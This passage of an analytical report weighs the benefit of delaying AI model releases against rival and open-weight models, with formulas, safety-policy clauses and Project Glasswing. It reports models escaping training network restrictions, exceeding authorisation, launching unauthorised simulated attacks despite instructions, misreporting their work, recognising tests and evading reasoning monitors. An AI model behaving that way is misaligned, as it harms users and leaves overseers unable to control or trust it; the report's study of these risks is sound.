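The substitution argument depends on someone who wants to cause harm and will look for another way to do it. Many harms from AI involve no such person, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to someone who was not seeking it.

Williams and colleagues point out that accidents of this kind are likely to increase with the number of people exposed. Their examples are bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and the psychological harm sometimes called "AI psychosis". The availability of a rival's unsafe model does not protect people who use a second one from these harms.

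A rival does affect the calculation in another way, because people who can't use the new model may use the rival instead. Let *a*ₘ be the accident rate per user of the new model and *a*ᵣ the rate for the models people would otherwise use. If a release would attract *N*ₙ people who currently use no model and *N*ₛ people who would switch from another, the number of accidents that a delay prevents is

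$$N_n a_m + N_s(a_m - a_r)$$

Suppose a new model would attract one million people who currently use no model and four million who would switch from rival models. If every model causes one serious accident per million users each month, delaying the release by a month prevents one accident, among the new users. If the new model causes accidents at twice the rate of the others, the delay prevents six. If it causes them at half the rate, the delay leads to 1.5 more accidents than an immediate release, because four million people spend another month using less safe models.

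To judge how a release affects the risk of accidents, a laboratory needs to know whether its model behaves better or worse than the ones people already use, which matters much more than whether the models are equally capable.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, is harder still to displace. In an example by Williams and colleagues, one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and a second model roughly doubles the probability. More generally, if each of *n* systems has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is

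$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 per cent, the probability of disaster is 1.99 per cent with two systems and about 9.6 per cent with ten, so each system adds nearly 1 percentage point. Another system adds much less only when the existing ones have already made disaster likely, which is why one developer's withdrawal made so little difference in the earlier example of three developers racing towards superintelligence.

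Independence is a strong assumption because companies build their models with similar methods, so a flaw could appear in all of them or in none. If the models always fail together, a second one adds no risk. Williams and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that several escaped models could interact and make each other more dangerous. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than the simple calculation implies.

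Delaying a release does not remove the risks of training and internal use, as the earlier break-ins during tests showed. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

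### GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model it had planned to release in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done.

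Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in OpenAI's tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and had not done.

The model's greater persistence probably made it more likely to exceed its authority, since an agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles may also try to get past deliberate ones, such as a missing permission.

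Rival models do not weaken the case for this delay the way they weaken the case for withholding a hacking tool. A customer whose agent deletes the wrong files did not want them deleted and would not have asked another company's model to do it. By withholding the model, OpenAI prevents the harm it would have done when customers used it.

The size of the benefit still depends on what those customers used in the meantime. Many would have stayed with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had described as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within authorised scope. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other organisations' software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes did so after AISI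 had explicitly told it that unlisted targets were off limits.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. A more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it starts. So the AISI result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's broader claim, but it means GPT-6 Astra was not a risk-free alternative. Jain's statement gave no figures for how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, if at all. The benefit of the delay depends on that difference.

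### What changed by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In the meantime, Mynavi News reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index. On the version of the index published with the release, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. If OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra only to keep its general capabilities from misusers, those rivals would have eroded the benefit within weeks, but their release did not correct GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions.

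The November documents give a mixed picture of whether OpenAI corrected it. According to the summary of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the new models' capabilities and risks, both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that involve working as an agent. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. thezvi quotes both findings.

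The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had withheld. The results on staying within scope are consistent with a return to roughly the September standard. On honest reporting, the second of Jain's two reasons for the delay, the new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. They may still be better than GPT-6.1 Astra, but the summary doesn't measure this.

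OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make good alignment scores less reassuring. thezvi argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve. His argument depends as much on predictions about future models as on these results, though the evidence of test recognition gives it some support.

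Some of the improvement came from safeguards outside the model. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened how it contains models during training and evaluation. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it also describes new "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and acknowledges that such requirements slow its releases. Better monitoring could reduce the harm from misaligned behaviour even if the model itself had not improved.

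### Clauses about competitors

Companies have written versions of the substitution argument into their safety policies. Most of these clauses concern safeguards or risk thresholds, and none sets a release date, but they can still shorten a delay. For example, a laboratory that is holding back a model because its filters are not good enough can release it sooner under a clause that allows weaker filters.

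Williams and colleagues found such language, explicit or implied, in the policies of six companies as they stood in October 2025:

| Company | How a competitor's model could matter | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases or develops a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in risk and stay more protective than the rival |
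| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have weaker security | Applies to the recommended security levels |
| Meta | A catastrophe would happen even without Meta's model | The model then falls below the "critical" threshold |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give the same help | Part of a broader assessment of risk |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give the same help | Names internet search, but not competitors' models |

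Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses are the most explicit, and they differ in when they take effect. OpenAI required itself to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor had acted. Anthropic could respond to a competitor that was merely on track to pass a threshold, so it could have lowered its safeguards on the basis of a forecast. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governmental authorities. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024 and kept that version in May 2025.

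Meta builds the comparison into its threshold by counting a model as critical only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies have released equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because the other could still enable the catastrophe, even though removing both would prevent it. Williams and colleagues note that Meta did not make clear how it applied the test in practice.

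These policies change quickly, so the 2025 wording shows how companies reasoned at the time but may not match their current rules. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the provision on security.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. The rule does not mention competitors. To assess how much a model could help novices with biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent model does not lower the assessed risk.

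The document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which contains the competitor clause. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the older framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing companies to take open models into account when they decide how well to secure their own. They find it less clear whether companies may do the same when they decide on safeguards for a model's behaviour.

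### Whether the least careful company sets the standard

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Williams and colleagues explain the central worry that one reckless company can lower the standard for the whole industry if every company may relax its safeguards to match a competitor. They observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

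OpenAI addresses this in the clause itself, which requires its safeguards to remain more protective than the competitor's. This prevents a race to weaken safeguards among companies that make the same promise, but it still lets them weaken theirs in response to a company that does not. If two companies have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and each may lower them only to a level above the other's, neither can move first and both stay at 10. If a third company makes no such promise and has safeguards rated 2, the first two may drop to just above 2, provided they judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

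Much therefore depends on whether a company can judge the effect on overall risk, which Williams and colleagues doubt. The company would have to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would add little risk. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to underestimate them. Even judging one's own model is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

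Anthropic justified the clause by arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small once another developer had passed the threshold. That can be true for misuse when the three conditions hold. It generally isn't true for accidents among Anthropic's own users, and it is true for loss of control only under special assumptions. A clause that applies the same reasoning to all three dangers is therefore too broad.

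Some critics reject the reasoning even where the arithmetic is right. They argue that a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus carelessly cannot excuse itself by pointing to another careless laboratory. The comparison is strong for accidents, since each laboratory can start its own outbreak. It is weaker for misuse, since a criminal denied one company's model may be just as well equipped with a rival's. Williams and colleagues mention that people in biosecurity do occasionally argue that the added risk is low if many laboratories already hold a virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

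Courts may not accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that he would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine. Some courts would hold every operator liable anyway. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later removes it because of a competitor would be in a particularly weak position, because it could not claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

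Competition does not always lower safety standards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and in 2026 OpenAI tightened its rules while its rivals were close behind. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, described work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment, and a month later the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had just had a serious security incident involving its own models, and a product that ignores instructions is bad for business, so the episode is weak evidence of how a company would act if a safeguard were expensive and omitting it harmed only third parties.

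A narrower clause, covering only misuse and only rival models with open weights, would be easier to defend. A company could then download the rival model and test it directly, without having to guess at hidden filters or whether the provider might tighten them later. It would still need to show that the people it worries about know of the rival model, can run it, and would gain nothing from having both models.

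## How long a delay keeps a capability out of general reach

Even when no public model can do what a new one can, another developer will probably publish an equal before long. From then on, holding the new model back keeps nothing from misusers. A simple, purely illustrative formula shows how this limits the benefit of a delay:

$$\text{misuse avoided} = (1 - s) \times u \times \min(D, L)$$

Here *u* is the monthly harm the new model would add if nothing like it existed, and *s* is the share of that harm misusers can already do with other models. *D* is the length of the delay in months, and *L* is the number of months until an equally capable model without effective safeguards is public. Only the smaller of *D* and *L* counts.

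Suppose the new model would add 100 frauds a month and its equal will be public in four months. The delay then avoids this many frauds:

| Uplift already available | Two-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 200 | 400 |
| 90 per cent (*s* = 0.9) | 20 | 40 |

The six-month delay is three times as long as the two-month one but prevents only twice as many frauds. After the fourth month the fraudsters have the other model, so the last two months prevent no further misuse, while honest customers still go without the delayed model. The share of the uplift that existing models already provide matters even more. When that share is 90 per cent, a six-month delay prevents only a fifth as many frauds as a two-month delay does when the share is zero.

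### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that other models give the same help until month *L* and then suddenly catch up. Rivals usually improve in steps. If public models close the gap at an even rate over *L* months, a delay no longer than *L* avoids

$$(1 - s) \times u \times \left(D - \frac{D^2}{2L}\right)$$

With *s* = 0 and *L* = 4, a two-month delay now avoids 150 frauds and a four-month delay avoids 200, so the first two months avoid three times as many frauds as the next two.

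A laboratory also has to guess *L*. Suppose *L* is equally likely to be one month or seven, for an average of four. A four-month delay then avoids 100 frauds if *L* is one month and 400 if it is seven, or 250 on average. If *L* were certain to be four months, the same delay would avoid 400. Uncertainty lowers the expected benefit because a rival that arrives early reduces it, while one that arrives after the delay has ended does not increase it.

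Delaying a release only postpones some harms. A month without a tool prevents the frauds someone would have committed with it that month, but a group planning a single attack on a power grid can wait. Delay helps against such a group only if the group gives up or the grid is harder to attack by the time the tool is available.

If the new model's own safeguards would stop most misuse after release, *u* is small and a delay prevents little misuse. The formula leaves out accidents and loss of control. It also treats *L* as independent of the laboratory's decision, which is wrong if rivals catch up by copying from released models.

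### How quickly the lead changes hands

Companies that keep their weights private often overtake one another within weeks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In a table of record holders, Epoch AI dates Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3, which overtook it, to 16 April. In scores Epoch AI published in 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days before GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it in December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led for 14 days before GPT-5.4 Pro passed it in March 2026.

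The margins in these cases were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the scores suggest that the leaders were close together but are weak evidence of their exact order. The leaders were not always so close. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the longest run at the top of the index.

TecAdmin (2026) lists four flagship releases within nine days in November 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on the 16th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. If one of these companies had held its flagship back for a month, it would have kept little general capability from the public, because people could have used one of the others.

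However, release dates are a poor record of when each company reached a capability. Google had already given cyber defenders a preview of Carbon in late October, and companies may speed up or delay a launch in response to competitors.

The November releases also matter less for misuse than one might expect from their number, because all of these models are closed and *L* in the formula runs until an equal model *without effective safeguards* is public. Anthropic offers a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to organisations it has verified. A model with working filters gives a criminal little help, so its release does not end the protection that a rival's delay provides. If the filters sometimes fail, part of the new ability is already available, and *s* rises.

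### How far behind the open models are

Open weights end the protection of a delay more surely, because users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the general index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap is therefore narrower than in 2024, but these figures don't show that it kept shrinking after 2025.

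Epoch AI also puts the 2026 gap at eight points on its index. Epoch calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equal nearly seven months of progress at the average pace. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now reached. A laboratory planning a delay needs to know how long open models will take to match its own model, and seven months may be a better estimate of that.

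*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same difference on another index. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model had reached 60.

There are more direct measurements for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 did only about as well as Claude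 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber benchmarks. This estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations ran different tests on different models, so the comparison does not show that the gap widened over the summer.

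Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far China trails America are also relevant. Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China to be three to six months behind, even though it estimates that sanctions make computing power about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. These figures are broadly consistent with Amodei's estimate that the American lead rarely exceeds six to twelve months.

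One of the longer estimates comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In spring 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general capability, 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open model and closed models, cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
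| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general capability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese and American developers, forecast | 3–6 months |

The disagreement matters more when the delay is long. In the original formula, with *u* = 100 and *s* = 0, a two-month delay avoids 200 frauds whether *L* is four months or eight. A six-month delay avoids 400 frauds if *L* is four months and 600 if it is eight. OpenAI waited 50 days between withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing its successor, which is shorter than any lag in the table. For delays of a few weeks, how much of the ability is already public matters more than the exact date of the next open-weight model.

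The published lags are also measured from when the first closed model reaches a given level. If a competitor released that model three months ago and open models follow four months after it, a laboratory that starts a delay today has only about one month of *L* left.

### Why a benchmark can give the wrong lag

A model's measured lag depends on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as models released two months earlier, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers could not easily have prepared for those. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On a well-known public test of software repairs, they scored 74 and 81 per cent.

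CAISI's estimate is therefore the more convincing of the two, but it is still an average over many skills. Its statistical model gives each AI model *i* one level of ability, *θᵢ*, and each task *j* one level of difficulty, *δⱼ*. The chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same overall ability score as one with the opposite strengths, so distinguishing them requires separate scores for each skill. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on a set of hard science questions, close to Claude Mythos Preview's 93 per cent. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

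No simple correction converts a model's lag in general capability into its lag in cybersecurity. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind in general capability and four months behind in cybersecurity, because it matched a December model overall and a February model on cyber tasks. In Epoch's figures, however, the lag is longer in cybersecurity than in general capability.

Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. The government institutes found it well behind at more demanding offensive work. Both findings can be right, since finding a flaw is only part of an attack. An expert who can write the attack code may already have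 all the help they need, while a novice still has to wait for a model that can write it for them.

How far Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, trails the strongest models depends on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 ExploitBench tasks the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar result on the firm's own test of long attacks. No model could solve any of it at the end of 2025, closed models began to do so in early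 2026, and Kimi K3 now can too.

A model that succeeds one time in ten may be good enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, and open-weight models are cheap to run. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On a defended network, though, failed attempts could alert the victim.

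Averages of past lags also include only the gaps that open models have closed. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41, so for the most serious exploits the gap was still open in July, and nobody could yet say how long it would last. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

All of these could make the true lag in a dangerous skill longer than the benchmark lag, but other features of the tests could make it shorter. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but a criminal using the public versions has to get past them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help in ten exploit-development tasks. A criminal who cannot get past a closed model's filters may therefore already get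 more help from a weaker open model.

Anyone can also improve an open-weight model after its release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after its own GLM-5.2. Both used the same base model, and Z.ai attributed every gain to further training, as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports. An estimate of *L* that assumes a rival must first train a large new model could be too long by months.

### Time to adapt

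The time other developers take to catch up limits how long a delay can keep a capability out of general reach, but it also gives society time to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this lag should exist. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. This has an "access effect", because more developers can afford that level, and a "performance effect", because every developer gets a better model for the same money. The largest investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers reach them later.

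A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. If the cost of a given capability halves every *h* months, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget can afford it after

$$h \times \log_2 k$$

months. With a halving time of six months, a developer with a quarter of the budget follows after 12 months, and one with a sixty-fourth after 36. This assumes that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms. It also assumes that followers have to train their own models. If someone steals or publishes the leader's weights, the wait is over at once.

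The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can keep track of the most advanced models, because training them takes enormous computing clusters. But they cannot keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, out of reach for long, because it gets cheaper every year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A permanent ban would have to cover more and more people and machines, and would become more intrusive and less effective.

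Toner calls the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She proposes using it for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

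Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing the date when the capability becomes widely available, which is why Toner supports limited delays. Forecasters and testers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. A secret delay may waste the time it gains because it gives people no warning. Suppose a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability today and an open-weight model will match it in six months. People have six months to prepare if the laboratory announces the discovery now, but only two if it says nothing until it releases its own model in month four.

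Releasing a closed model immediately would also give defenders six months, provided its safeguards held. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before the same abilities are available without safeguards. Delaying the closed model adds to that time only if releasing it would directly help people misuse it or help rivals catch up sooner.

### When the time is too short

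Preparation may take longer than the lag. If it takes *A* months from the first warning and the buffer lasts *B* months, people remain exposed for

$$\max(0, A - B)$$

months after the capability becomes widely available. A hospital network that needs 24 months to replace its old systems, and gets six months' warning, is exposed for 18 months. The buffer is not useless to it, because without any warning it would be exposed for all 24. But the gain depends on the hospital starting work when the warning comes.

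Attackers can adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more optimistic about open models. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, and he argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His argument is strongest for defences that spread as software, but these do little for a hospital that cannot install them.

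Defensive work can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. For those flaws, the time that mattered was the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it, regardless of how far open models were behind the frontier.

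Toner acknowledges that the buffer could fail in other ways. A new technique might suddenly make existing public models much better at hacking, or several dangerous capabilities might arrive at once, along with economic and political upheaval. She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that a buffer would help against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals using new tools but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

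Finally, governments may not review the open models that end the buffer. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web writes that it reportedly did not cover open ones. Officials could therefore learn a lot about a capability when it first appears in a closed model, but get no advance notice before anyone can download a model that has it.

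## What happens when defenders get the model first

If nobody outside the laboratory has the new model, delaying its release stops preventing misuse once an equally capable model without effective safeguards is public. Part of the benefit lasts afterward if defenders have the model during the delay. For example, a browser flaw that the maker fixes in May is still fixed in October, whichever model an attacker uses by then.

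Suppose that a new model can find 100 exploitable flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with access to it fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After *t* months the number left is

$$S(t) = 100 \times 0.8^t$$

That leaves 80 flaws after one month, 64 after two and about 51 after three. Now suppose that a rival model that can find the same flaws becomes public after four months, without safeguards. The table compares how many flaws attackers could find and use with a model of this strength:

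| Who gets the new model | At the start | After 4 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once, without effective safeguards | 100 | 41 | 17 |
| Nobody outside the laboratory | 0 | 100 | 41 |
| Defenders only | 0 | 41 | 17 |

If the laboratory keeps the model from everyone, attackers and defenders both start work in the fourth month, with all 100 flaws still open. Giving defenders the model first avoids this without exposing every flaw on the first day.

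The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes the general idea in *Asymmetry by Design* and calls it "differential access". Attackers and defenders want much the same capabilities, so a developer can shift the balance between them by choosing who gets access first and how much they get.

### What a smaller stock of flaws is worth

Halving the number of flaws does not halve the number of break-ins, because an attacker often needs only one way in. If a system has five flaws and defenders have a 20 per cent chance of fixing each one every month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is 97 per cent after three months and still about 30 per cent after a year. Attacks that require several flaws in sequence are easier to stop, because fixing any one of those flaws blocks the attack. If an attack needs two particular flaws, the chance that both are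 still open after three months is 26 per cent.

The benefit also depends on whether the rival model would have found the same flaws. If the first model could find only half of the flaws the rival can find, about 76 per cent of the rival's flaws are still open to attackers after three months of repairs, compared with 51 per cent if the first model could find them all.

There is some evidence that models from different companies lead their users to the same flaws. In June, The Hacker News (2026) listed flaws that OpenAI's cyber defence programme had helped to uncover, including several in dnsmasq, a small program that handles network addresses. Two of them, CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892 (their entries in a shared catalogue of known flaws), also appear in Anthropic's public list of its own findings. Two flaws are far too few to estimate how common this overlap is.

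Firefox is a less encouraging example. Its developers fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI reported 81 more serious ones, found with a newer model, so repairs made with one model evidently leave flaws that a later one can find.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The fullest test of the method so far began in February 2026, when Anthropic started using an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on sale. The company said selected organisations would use it to repair important software before others had models of similar strength (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

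The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

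By then Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a video program, that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these by the announcement, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99 per cent of the findings were still unfixed.

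The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Others suspected that the restriction was marketing.

An update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which delivers a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It predicted that many other companies would have similar models within six to twelve months.

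In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. Yet it released a safer public version that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. This suggests that Anthropic dealt with its remaining doubt about the safeguards by blocking more requests, including some legitimate ones.

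The partners therefore had exclusive access to the model for about two months after the announcement. AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 showed that other models were not far behind.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Users are protected from a flaw only after they install a patch, which is a corrected piece of code. Before that, someone has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, and tell the software's maintainers, who then have to write and release the patch. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of most of these steps for open-source software. The count covers findings since November 2025 by all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

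| Step | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Candidate flaws first have to wait for a person to check them, and outside firms had reviewed about one in six. This problem is older than Mythos Preview. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes an Anthropic researcher who had several hundred Linux crashes he could not report, because he had not had time to validate them and did not want to send the maintainers "potential slop". When people already have more suspected flaws than they can check, a model that finds more adds little to their defences unless it also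 helps check them.

Even confirmed flaws are not always reported right away. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them to the maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known to the maintainers, so they needed no report. Anthropic says many of the others had not yet been reported because of limited capacity.

Maintainers are the next constraint. Many are volunteers, and in May some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws. By November maintainers had released patches for about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

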